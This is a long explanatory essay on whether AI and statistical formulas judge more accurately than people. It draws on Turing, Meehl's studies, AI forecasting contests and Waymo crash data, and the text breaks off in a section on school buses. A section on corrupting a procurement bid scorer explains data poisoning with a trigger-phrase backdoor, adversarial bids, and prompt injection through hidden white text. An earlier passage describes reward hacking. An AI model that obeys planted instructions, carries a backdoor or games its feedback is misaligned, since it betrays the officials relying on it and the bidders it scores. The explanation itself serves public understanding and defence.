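# Would a thinking machine be more reliably correct than people, and can its decisions be corrupted?

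## What would it mean for a machine to be always correct?

Governments, banks and hospitals let computers make or advise on some of their decisions, such as which applicant gets a loan, which patient sees a doctor first, or which firm wins a contract. Many of these computers run artificial intelligence (AI), a loose name for programs that do work people would normally call thinking. Some people expect such a machine, unlike a human decision-maker, to be always right and impossible to corrupt. This hope is older than the computer, and there is a reasonable case for it.

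The case for a machine that is always correct starts from the fact that it carries out its instructions exactly every time, which is enough to make it correct at arithmetic. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) makes the point in a fictional treatise on machines: "Our sum-engines never drop a figure, nor our looms a stitch." In February 1947, the English mathematician Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society that digital computers can also be as accurate as their users like, because they hold numbers as strings of digits of any length. Greater accuracy takes a little more equipment, but no finer machining or better temperature control (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*).

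A machine also has no interests and does not tire. A judge may be hungry, in debt, frightened, or related to the defendant. A program cannot take a bribe or favour a relative, and it treats the nine-hundredth file of the day exactly as it treated the first. On this view, the usual causes of bad decisions do not affect it.

The most ambitious part of the case is that a thinking machine could correct itself. If people can find flaws in a machine's reasoning, a machine more intelligent than they are should find them sooner, along with flaws people would miss, and repair them. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing expected machines to modify their own programs in light of their results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a principle of epistemic deference in *Superintelligence* (2014). As the EA Forum summarises it, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true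 than ours, so humanity should defer to them whenever feasible.

We need evidence to tell whether only interests and fatigue distort decisions, and whether an intelligent thinker really does find its own errors. But anyone who knows how computers work can judge what exact execution guarantees, as Turing did at the very start of computing.

### Two ways of being wrong

The 1950 paper is famous for the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In it Turing also works through a list of things that people had declared machines unable to do. One of them is to make mistakes. He found this a curious complaint, and was tempted to ask whether machines are any the worse for it. Then he looked for a sensible reading. Perhaps the critics meant that the interrogator could unmask the machine with a few sums, since no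 person is so accurate. But a machine built to win the game, he answered, would slip in wrong answers on purpose. (In his own specimen dialogue the respondent takes half a minute over 34957 plus 70764 and types 105621, which is a hundred short. He does not comment on it.)

Turing's more serious answer was that the complaint confuses two kinds of mistake. An *error of functioning* happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine do something it wasn't designed to do. Philosophers usually ignore such faults and discuss "abstract machines", mathematical fictions that by definition never make errors of functioning. An *error of conclusion* becomes possible once someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that types a false equation has made an error of conclusion, even if every part worked perfectly. Turing's extreme example is a machine that does nothing but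 type "0 = 1" over and over.

A less perverse and more relevant case is a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, which means generalising from the cases it has met to cases it has not. "We must expect such a method to lead occasionally to erroneous results," Turing wrote. A page earlier he had given a human example: most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. All the evidence the children had met supported a false generalisation, so they were wrong without any malfunction.

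Exact execution therefore removes nearly all errors of functioning, but it removes errors of conclusion only where the instructions are themselves a sure method of getting the right answer, as the rules of addition are. Turing was wary even about numerical work. In his 1947 lecture he pointed out that a human "computer", a person who calculates for a living, has some common sense about how accurate an answer is. A digital machine lacks that safeguard, so mathematicians have to prove limits on the error, because the machine keeps only so many digits of each number and small roundings can pile up over a long calculation. He wanted programmers to make the machine repeatedly test identities that ought to hold, and stop when one failed. He also warned that it would take every instruction literally, "without any sense of humour or sense of proportion", so a user who did not say exactly what he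 meant was bound to have trouble.

The same lecture contains the sentence people most often quote on this subject: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." Its meaning in the lecture is narrower than it sounds out of context, where it reads as a general maxim that clever things are fallible. Turing was describing the Automatic Computing Engine, a machine then under design at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and had just said that he and his colleagues wanted a machine that could learn from experience. He then raised an objection. Logicians had shown that for certain systems of logic no machine can sort every provable formula from every unprovable one, so a machine built for that job must give no answer on some formulae. According to the objection, a human mathematician would search for new methods of proof and eventually find an answer.

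Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. He argued that it fails to answer some questions only because its critics require it never to answer wrongly. Without that requirement, its builders could have it give occasional wrong answers instead. Mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques, and their colleagues overlook the blunders and give them another chance, but the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". Several theorems, he said, state almost exactly that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent, but they do not limit how much intelligence a machine may show if nobody claims that it is infallible.

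Read this way, the remark means that a machine facing problems with no sure method must sometimes either give no answer or give a wrong one. Turing held this view for years. In his 1945 proposal for the machine, he already wrote of intelligence at the risk of "occasional serious mistakes", and in a radio talk of about 1951 he called the mathematician's errors an "unavoidable corollary" of the power to find new methods. None of this proves that a particular machine must err at a particular everyday task, and other proofs apply more directly to systems that learn from examples. But a system can have a perfect record if it passes every hard case to someone else, so its accuracy rate means little unless we also know how often it answers.

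### How a learning system is made

Turing's inductive machine was hypothetical, but today it is the ordinary kind. In an invented example, a ministry buys roads, school meals and software, and wants a computer to score firms' bids.

Officials could have the program written by hand. They decide that price counts for 60 points, experience for 25 and delivery date for 15, and a programmer writes those rules as code. Turing compared this sort of machine to a clerk with a book of rules, who has "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". If a score looks wrong, an auditor can read the code, find the line responsible and ask who wrote it.

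Or the ministry could use a *learning system*, a program whose behaviour engineers fit to examples or feedback instead of writing it out rule by rule. It has an archive of, say, 20,000 old bids, each marked as won or lost. These are the *training data*. Engineers turn every bid into a row of numbers: the price relative to the ministry's own estimate, the firm's years in business, its count of late deliveries. The system multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

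s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here the x's describe the bid, and p is the estimated chance that it wins. The weights w and the constant b are the *parameters*, and at first their values are arbitrary. Training adjusts them to raise a numerical score called the *objective*. A common choice takes the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to each old bid's actual outcome, then averages these over the archive. If a bid won and the system had given it a 0.9 chance, that bid contributes about −0.11. At 0.6 it contributes −0.51, and at 0.1 it contributes −2.30. The training program works out whether a small change up or down in each parameter would raise the average, makes all the changes, and repeats this thousands of times.

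Nobody writes a rule that late deliveries count against a firm. If past committees held late deliveries against firms, training pushes the weight on late deliveries below zero. Larger systems have millions or billions of parameters and many layers of arithmetic instead of one sum, but engineers fit them on the same principle. A *large language model* is a learning system trained to continue text and then adjusted to answer questions and follow instructions. In the first stage, its examples are passages of writing, and the objective rises when the model gives a high probability to the word that came next.

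The later adjustment uses feedback. Officials might read the system's assessments and mark them as good or poor, and engineers then shift the parameters to make the kind of output the officials approved more likely. Turing sketched something close to this in 1950. He imagined a simple "child machine" in which a punishment signal makes whatever came just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes it more likely. He taught one such machine a few things, though by his own account the method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also recognized that a pupil who receives only rewards and punishments cannot take in more information than those signals carry, so the teacher needs a richer channel as well. In present systems, the training examples provide much of that channel.

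When feedback makes the officials' approval the objective, the system may come to produce assessments that officials like, whether or not the assessments are sound. Engineers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on an objective without doing what it was meant to measure.

After training the system, the ministry usually freezes its parameters and uses it to score new bids. Each score is an induction from old bids to a new one, so the method is inherently prone to errors of conclusion. These errors become more likely under *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it meets in use. For example, if the ministry starts buying solar parks and the archive contains none, the formula still returns a score that looks as precise as any other.

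An auditor who wants to know why a bid lost is also worse off than before. With three or four weights she could still read the rule from the parameters. With billions she cannot, and the engineers who did the training may not be able to help her much. Turing expected this too: a learning machine's teacher, he wrote, will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He added that learnt processes never give complete certainty of result, since if they did nobody could unlearn them. (The sentence just before, as the journal printed it, has human fallibility being "omitted" from a machine taught in this way. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, presumes a misprint, and the remark about certainty bears him out.)

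### Correct by which standard?

Machines look infallible at arithmetic partly because nobody disputes the right answers. It is harder to say what the right answer is when judging a bid. One file in the archive describes a firm with a low price and a good record that lost because the committee's chairman disliked its owner. The trained system reads the file and predicts that the bid loses. Whether that is correct depends on whether the system is supposed to predict the committee's decision or judge the bid on its merits.

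The system was correct when measured against the *human label*, the word "lost" in the archive. It also did well on the *objective*, which rewards agreement with the label. It was wrong by the *norm*, a procurement law that requires equal treatment, because it endorsed an award that the law forbids. The *fact* that the ministry presumably cares about, whether this firm would have built the road on time and at the agreed price, is missing because the firm never got to build it. The same is true of every losing bid in the archive, so the ministry can check the system's judgement of winners against what they built but can never check its judgement of losers in the same way. A vendor who reports that the system is "97 per cent correct" has probably measured it against labels, because labels are what an archive contains. Butler's treatise makes a similar distinction. Its fictional author admires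 sum-engines but doubts that it will ever be safe to put much trust in the "moral sense of any machine".

Even once the standard is fixed, people tend to confuse three properties. *Accuracy* is the share of cases a system gets right. *Consistency* means giving the same judgement to the same case. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives each of many firms an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, about 80 per cent of them should do so.

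A system can have any of these without the others. A system that rejects every bid from the north of the country is perfectly consistent, even if many of those bids are good. If 70 per cent of firms in a country finish on time, a system that gives every firm a 70 per cent chance is consistent and well calibrated but useless for choosing between them. A system that is right nine times in ten but always reports 99 per cent confidence is fairly accurate but dangerously miscalibrated. Over a thousand contracts, a ministry relying on its figures would plan for about ten failures when there would be about a hundred.

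The case for the infallible machine relies heavily on consistency. Researchers who study judgement divide error into *noise*, which is unsystematic (two officials, or one official on two days, score the same bid differently), and *bias*, which is systematic (the scores are wrong in the same direction). Exact execution and freedom from fatigue protect well against noise, but not completely, since developers commonly let a language model pick its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. They don't protect against bias at all. A fixed formula repeats its bias on every case, and if every ministry in the country buys the same scorer, the ministries make *correlated errors*, meaning they all go wrong on the same bids. Ten separate committees would make at least some different mistakes, so a firm that lost unfairly in one town might win in the next.

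### Four ways to corrupt a bid scorer

For a machine, it is useful to define corruption more broadly than bribery, as any process that diverts the system's decisions from their proper purpose, whether accidentally or deliberately. The bid scorer is a good example because public contracts attract people with the money and motive to influence decisions, and because governments have begun to try using AI in procurement. In 2025, Albania gave an AI system the title of minister, with a portfolio covering public tenders.

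The system can go wrong without anyone tampering with it. Suppose that for twenty years committees favoured firms from the capital, some out of favouritism and some out of habit. The archive records those awards as wins, so the system learns to reproduce them. If the engineers delete the firms' addresses, the system may still infer them from telephone codes or lists of earlier clients. It then applies the retired committees' preference to every new bid, and its decimal scores make that preference look like a measurement.

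Somebody may also tamper with the archive on purpose. *Data poisoning* means planting examples in the training data to change what a system learns. A contractor who works on the ministry's records could insert a few hundred invented bids that share an odd phrase, such as "delivery in the fullest sense", and mark them all as winners. If this works, the trained system scores ordinary bids normally but gives a high score to any bid containing the phrase. This is a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the *trigger*, is present. Tests on ordinary bids would not reveal it, because those bids lack the phrase.

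A bidder with no access to the archive still controls the bid itself. By submitting many versions, or by practising on a similar system of its own, a firm can find out which wording or layout of figures raises the score, then change those without changing anything about the road. Researchers call the result an *adversarial input*, an input designed to make a trained system decide wrongly. If the scorer is a language model that reads whole documents, a cruder method is to add a line in white type on a white page telling the reader to rate this bid highest. A human official would never see the line, but the model may treat it as an instruction from the ministry. This is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

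The people who run the system can also corrupt its decisions. They choose which years of the archive go into training, what the objective rewards, and which contracts are small enough to bypass the scorer. They could retrain it five times and keep the version that most favors a friend's firm, or let that firm test its bid before the deadline. Every error check would pass, because the machine would be doing what they set it to do. The machine's lack of interests wouldn't prevent this, since its decisions would serve theirs. In his 1947 lecture, Turing divided the people around a computer into its "servants", who feed it cards and repair it, and its "masters", who write its instructions. He thought the masters, who were mathematicians, might one day feel their jobs threatened and protect them by surrounding their work with mystery and answering awkward suggestions with "well chosen gibberish".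 An official who wanted to steer a contract would have a stronger reason to do the same, and a system that few outsiders can read would make it easier.

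## When do machines judge better than people, and why?

A bid scorer could have all of these weaknesses and still judge better than the committee it replaced. For about a century, researchers have tested this sort of claim by giving experts and a formula the same cases and checking which was right more often once the outcomes were known. The formula has usually matched or beaten the experts, even when it was simple enough to work out on paper.

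### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl defined the comparison between human and mechanical judgment in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He separated collecting information from combining it into a prediction, and asked only which of two ways of combining it works better. A psychiatrist, for example, may collect facts by interview, test or observation. In what Meehl called clinical prediction, a person then thinks the facts over and reaches a view. In mechanical prediction, an equation or a table converts the facts into an answer, and anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer.

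The earliest study he found was published in 1928 by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, on prisoners paroled in Illinois. Burgess picked 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work record, and gave each man a point for every factor in his favour. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points did. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Later accounts differ on how many psychiatrists took part and on exactly where they did worse than the tally. But *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) points out that the tally produced a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists made none for a sizable fraction. The tally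 was still more accurate overall, even though skipping hard cases should have improved the psychiatrists' record.

By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them. (Meehl had counted one as a win for the experts, but a later critic found a statistical error that made it a tie.) The experts often had more information than the formula. In a 1943 comparison, counsellors and an equation both predicted the grades of new college students. The equation used an aptitude score and the student's school grades. The counsellors had both of these, plus several more tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. They did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men.

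Experts are still useful, because many of the formulas relied on their observations. One scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock used 30 items that staff rated from the patient's history and examination, some as impressionistic as whether the patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission, and the psychiatrists for 52 per cent. *Clinstix*, a set of lecture notes (Vrieze, 2016), gives a starker case. Pathologists rated biopsies from 193 people who died of Hodgkin's disease, and their ratings were unrelated to how long the patients survived. A formula built from those same ratings did predict survival, so the pathologists had noticed the relevant features but had not weighted them correctly.

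The psychologist William Grove and four colleagues later gathered every comparison of experts and formulas they could find in English since the 1920s that dealt with health or human behaviour. The 136 studies covered matters from diagnosis to parole violations to the bankruptcy of firms. They left out studies in which the experts and the formula had judged different cases, or in which only the experts could decline to answer. In the studies they kept, the experts usually had more information than the formula, and never less. They counted a result as a win if the gap was at least as big as the one between 50 and 60 per cent correct. Grove and Meehl report 64 wins for the formula, 64 draws and 8 wins for the experts, though the final version, published in 2000, moves one of the formula's wins to the draws. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate.

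The eight exceptions shared no obvious feature that would identify a field where experts excel. Experience and training made little difference. Interviews seem to have hurt the experts' judgement. According to Vrieze's notes on the final version, the formula's lead was 0.2 on the study's scale where experts had interview material and 0.07 where they didn't. A separate review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), which Recht summarises, covered 48 predictions. Statistical methods did better in 52 per cent of them, clinicians did better in 10 per cent, and the two were level in 38 per cent.

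The evidence that formulas combine facts at least as well as experts is about as strong as evidence in social science gets. It is much weaker evidence that a machine would always be right. In nearly half the studies, formulas and experts did about equally well, though Grove and Meehl would still choose the formula in those cases because it costs less. A formula that is right 60 per cent of the time beats an expert who is right half the time, but it is still wrong in two cases out of five.

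### Bias, noise and the price of each

The formula's main advantage is that it doesn't waver. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the arithmetic behind this is "completely trivial" and yet extremely important:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose an official forecasts how many months late each new road will be. Each of her errors is b + d, where b is her average error (the bias) and d is how far that error differs from the average. The squared error is b² + 2bd + d². Because the d's average to zero, so does 2bd, and her average squared error over all the roads is b² plus the average of d². The noise is the square root of the average of d².

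Suppose the official's forecasts are two months too optimistic on average, and her errors vary around that average with a standard deviation, or noise, of four months. Her mean squared error is 2² + 4² = 20. A formula that reproduces her average judgement of each kind of road is just as optimistic but has no noise, so its error is 2² + 0² = 4. Another ministry fits a formula to records that contractors have slanted, and its forecasts are always five months too optimistic. That formula has no noise either, but its error is 5² = 25, which is worse than the official's.

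A formula with no noise beats this official as long as its bias stays below the square root of 20, or about four and a half months. A consistent formula can therefore be quite biased and still be more accurate, which helps to explain why such crude formulas outperform people. But above that limit the formula does worse than the official, and nobody can tell from its consistency whether its bias is that large.

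Noise is also much easier to measure than bias. An organisation can give several employees the same case and compare their answers without knowing which answer is right. Kahneman describes an insurance company that tried this with its underwriters. Executives expected the judgements to differ by about 10 per cent, but they differed by about 55 per cent. To measure bias, the company would need to know the correct answers. A firm that buys a formula to eliminate noise will therefore see straight away that it works, but may not notice for years that the formula is biased.

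### A copy that beats the original

Goldberg (1970) showed in *Man Versus Model of Man* that a formula built to imitate an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. He used data that Meehl had collected, in which 29 clinical psychologists each rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, 861 psychiatric patients seemed from their scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of 11 questionnaire scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He didn't use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the formulas, so each one modeled only how that psychologist judged patients.

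Twenty-five of the 29 models predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied. This wasn't because the models had already seen the cases. When Goldberg fitted them to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the model still won 72 per cent of the time. The gain was small, however, as the correlations with the actual diagnosis show (0 would be useless and 1 perfect):

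| Predictor | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula (three scales added, two subtracted) | 0.44 |
| Best weighting of all 11 scales for these patients | 0.46 |

Making a psychologist consistent added 0.03. Averaging all 29 added 0.07, as one would expect from the arithmetic of noise: if four officials with the error figures above make independent errors, their average keeps the bias of 2 but halves the noise to 2, and the mean squared error falls from 20 to 8. The big improvement came from choosing weights that fitted the diagnoses instead of the psychologists' ideas about them. Most of what the typical psychologist lacked was therefore a better rule, and copying her more faithfully could not supply one. (The "actual"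 diagnoses were themselves labels from hospitals and clinics, so even the best formula was predicting what other clinicians had concluded.)

The weights don't have to be very good. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that formulas whose weights come from intuition, or are all equal, also beat clinical intuition at predicting numerical outcomes from numerical data. But the weights do need the right sign. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a formula that simulates them will reproduce it. The ministry's bid scorer simulates the committee in this way.

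### When the formula must win

Recht thinks Meehl's result is true almost by definition if the question has a short list of possible answers, a machine can read the information, and people and machines are judged by their average score over many cases.

An example shows how bias and noise each add to forecasting error. Of 100 firms with identical records, 70 will finish on time. Each forecast p gets a penalty of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the firm finishes on time and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasting 0.7 for every firm gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Forecasting 0.9 for every firm gives 0.25. An official who says 0.6 on some days and 0.8 on others, regardless of which firms will finish on time, gets 0.22. Compared with forecasting 0.7, overconfidence adds 0.04 to the penalty, the square of a bias of 0.2, and wavering adds 0.01, the square of a noise of 0.1.

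Nobody who sees only these records can do better than 0.21. A table of past success rates will get close to that as long as new firms behave like old ones. In a section titled "A Rigged Game", Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that whoever chooses the score has already chosen the best method, and that if the score is an average, the best method is statistical.

A ministry that awards thousands of contracts does care about averages, so I wouldn't dismiss the evidence for that reason. I think the more useful part of Recht's argument is about decisions outside the rules.

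 "What should the ministry build?" has no short list of answers, and Meehl himself thought that human expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

 

Statistical rules also work only when the future resembles the past, and Recht notes that they become outdated. Technology companies therefore retrain their systems constantly, but some medical risk scores stay the same for decades even though they lose their accuracy within years. The 136 studies are also limited to decisions for which somebody has managed to build a formula, because researchers otherwise have nothing to compare with the expert.

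Recht also complains that averages neglect the individual. A doctor or trial judge may weigh benefits that scores leave out, and the person in front of them cares more about his own case than about the success rate. Grove and Meehl had already answered part of this with an example. If a dictator made you play Russian roulette once, with either a revolver that had one live round or a revolver that had five, you would not call the odds irrelevant because you were playing only once. The reply is convincing about odds, but it doesn't address the benefits left out of the score, since a success rate covers only the outcomes that somebody decided to count.

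### The broken leg

Meehl himself offered a better defence of clinicians. Suppose an equation gives a 0.84 probability that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, but we then learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would overrule the equation, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare. Each such fact may be rare, but there are so many different ones that together they could affect a sizable share of cases.

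Grove and Meehl answer that if experts were usually right when they overruled the formula, they would do better than it overall, because the two are equally accurate where they agree. The studies show that experts don't do better, so most of their departures from the formula must be mistakes. The "broken legs" that parole boards and psychotherapists believe they have found are unlike a hip cast. Everyone can see a cast and knows how it will affect an evening out, whereas a parole board has to guess both a man's state of mind and what will follow from it.

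Grove and Meehl concede a gap in this argument. Experts also depart from the formula because they weigh ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, and these errors could outweigh a smaller number of sound exceptions. An expert who stopped making exceptions might then do even worse. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement with the formula. They suggested that experts follow the formula by default and overrule it only when the exception is as clear as a leg in a cast.

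### Current AI systems against experts

An equation from the 1950s could account for a cast only if somebody had included a variable for casts, but a large language model can read the nurse's note that mentions one. As Recht says, machines can read a growing range of information, so they can compete with people on a growing range of questions.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, tested 16 language models and 60 practising physicians on 60 outpatient cases chosen from a library of 349 cases from 62 hospitals. Five senior experts scored the anonymised reports on nine aspects of diagnosis and treatment. The researchers see potential for the models in this field. The patients were real, but the models and physicians worked from prepared case records, so the test leaves out examining a patient and deciding what to write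 down. A high score shows that a report resembles what senior practitioners would approve, but it doesn't show that the patient would recover.

Forecasting offers a cleaner test, because predictions can be checked against what happens. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models, and reported projections that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants had forecast things like the price of Brent crude oil and whether American states or EU countries would restrict the building of data centres. They earned points for getting close to the eventual answer and for doing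 so early. The events hadn't happened yet, so no system could have learned the answers in training.

Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning bot and estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. That makes the result more impressive as a sign of how cheap good forecasts have become. It is weaker evidence that AI has overtaken the best people, because the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and a four-month contest can't test forecasts over several years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls such tournament wins "exhibition results", although its writer works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and so has some reason to favour the machines. The article gives more weight to evidence of a tie, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable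 from skilled human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench.

These machines do well for a different reason from Meehl's formulas. In the older studies, the experts had at least as much information as the formula, and lost because they combined it badly. The forecasting agents gather far more information than a person could. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another, and its human colleague says a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He also says the agent sometimes misapplies probability, is sometimes too sure of its reasoning, and misses connections that other forecasters make. The companies that sell these forecasts aim to define a probability, not to guarantee a result, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

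Decisions also require conditional forecasts, which the tournaments mostly leave out. A ministry choosing between two contractors needs to know how late the road will be if it hires each one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, but reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tried them about a year earlier. Experts who spoke to the essay's author thought AI was still behind the top human forecasters on these questions, but expected gradual improvement.

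## What does the record of driverless cars show?

A person can ignore a forecast, but a driverless car acts on its own decisions, and a bad decision can kill somebody. The largest public comparison between such a machine and people comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities. Software drives the cars, though they can ask remote staff for advice in unusual situations.

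By the end of June 2026 the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. The company estimates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies that the cars had about three and human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were down by 82 per cent (357 fewer), as were crashes with any reported injury (841 fewer). The figures include every crash, whoever was at fault.

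| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

### Where the human figure comes from

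Waymo's crashes are fairly easy to count because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, requires companies to report their driverless crashes. Nobody keeps an equally complete record for human drivers. Waymo's researchers estimate the human crash rate from police reports in the counties where its cars operate. They leave out freeways and divide the number of crashed passenger vehicles by the miles people drove. They count vehicles instead of crashes because when two human drivers collide, both drivers' miles are in the human total, but when a Waymo collides with a human-driven car, only the Waymo's miles are in Waymo's total.

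The researchers then adjust the human crash rates in two ways. Busy districts have more crashes, so they give most weight to the rates in the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raise the rate for injury crashes, because the regulator estimates that 32 per cent of these are never reported to the police. They don't raise the rates for serious-injury and airbag crashes, which if anything biases those two comparisons against Waymo.

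The correction for unreported crashes favours Waymo, but not by much. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82 to about 74 per cent.

The company stands to gain from a good result. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. But most of the miles in the current total were driven after that paper. Critics want more independent evaluations, according to Quartz. They also point out that the cars stay on city roads mapped in advance and that severe crashes are too rare to provide a large sample.

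### What outsiders found

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with the reporting problem by judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash, rather than by estimating how many human drivers' crashes went unreported. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. They read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and ignored damage to the cars' expensive sensors, which a light knock can break. They judged that only 22 per cent of the crashes were worth reporting, or possibly worth reporting.

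Driverless Waymos were in 64 of these crashes over 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for people driving in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The two analyses differ much more on San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. They did not correct for unreported crashes, and they used the whole urban area, including Oakland, where Waymo's cars did not operate. The choice of comparison therefore changes the human rate about fivefold. Even against the lower rate, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer injury crashes. When Teoh and colleagues included crashes without injuries, Waymo had 35 per cent fewer crashes in San Francisco. In Austin its rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but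 that result is based on two crashes.

This study is not wholly independent either. Its mileage figures come from Waymo, and two of its authors had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo employees. It is also a preprint, and judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective. Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92 per cent fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers, and 90 per cent fewer than against people driving the newest cars. Newer vehicles alone therefore don't explain the advantage, although Waymo took part in that research too.

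*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), by the same author, compares the kinds of crash instead of their frequency. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' crash reports into the categories of a national sample of police reports. This method needs no mileage, so it can include companies that don't publish theirs, but it can't show whether driverless cars or human drivers crash more often. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share involving only one vehicle was also much smaller. In rear-end collisions, the driverless car was rarely the one that ran into the other.

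The difference in injuries is partly due to empty cars, since about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside. In Jang's comparison, 28 per cent of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of human crashes. When only occupied driverless cars are counted, the figure rises to 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Empty cars affect Waymo's airbag figures less, because its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard.

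There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on ordinary city streets, but that average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues note that crashing less often than people does not by itself make the cars safe, and that their crash rate could also be compared with how well a person *can* drive. The evidence on deaths is limited. The human rate in Teoh and colleagues' study is one involvement in a fatal crash every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in only about six fatal crashes over all the miles they have driven, and the company says it cannot yet draw a statistical conclusion.

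The result also does not extend to driverless cars in general. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. One of them, Cruise, stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, responded to the insurers' study by complaining that people had expected driverless cars "to be flawless" while quietly accepting deaths caused by human drivers, according to GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. His complaint is hard to fault as an argument about averages, but Waymo's mistakes have a different pattern from people's, which crash rates mostly don't show.

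### The school buses

American drivers have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out a stop sign, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 Waymo's cars began to break this rule by slowing or stopping for the bus, then driving on while its lights were still flashing. Michigan Public (2025) reported on a letter from the Austin school district, which said that one car drove past a bus "only moments after a student crossed in front" of the car, while the student was still in the road.

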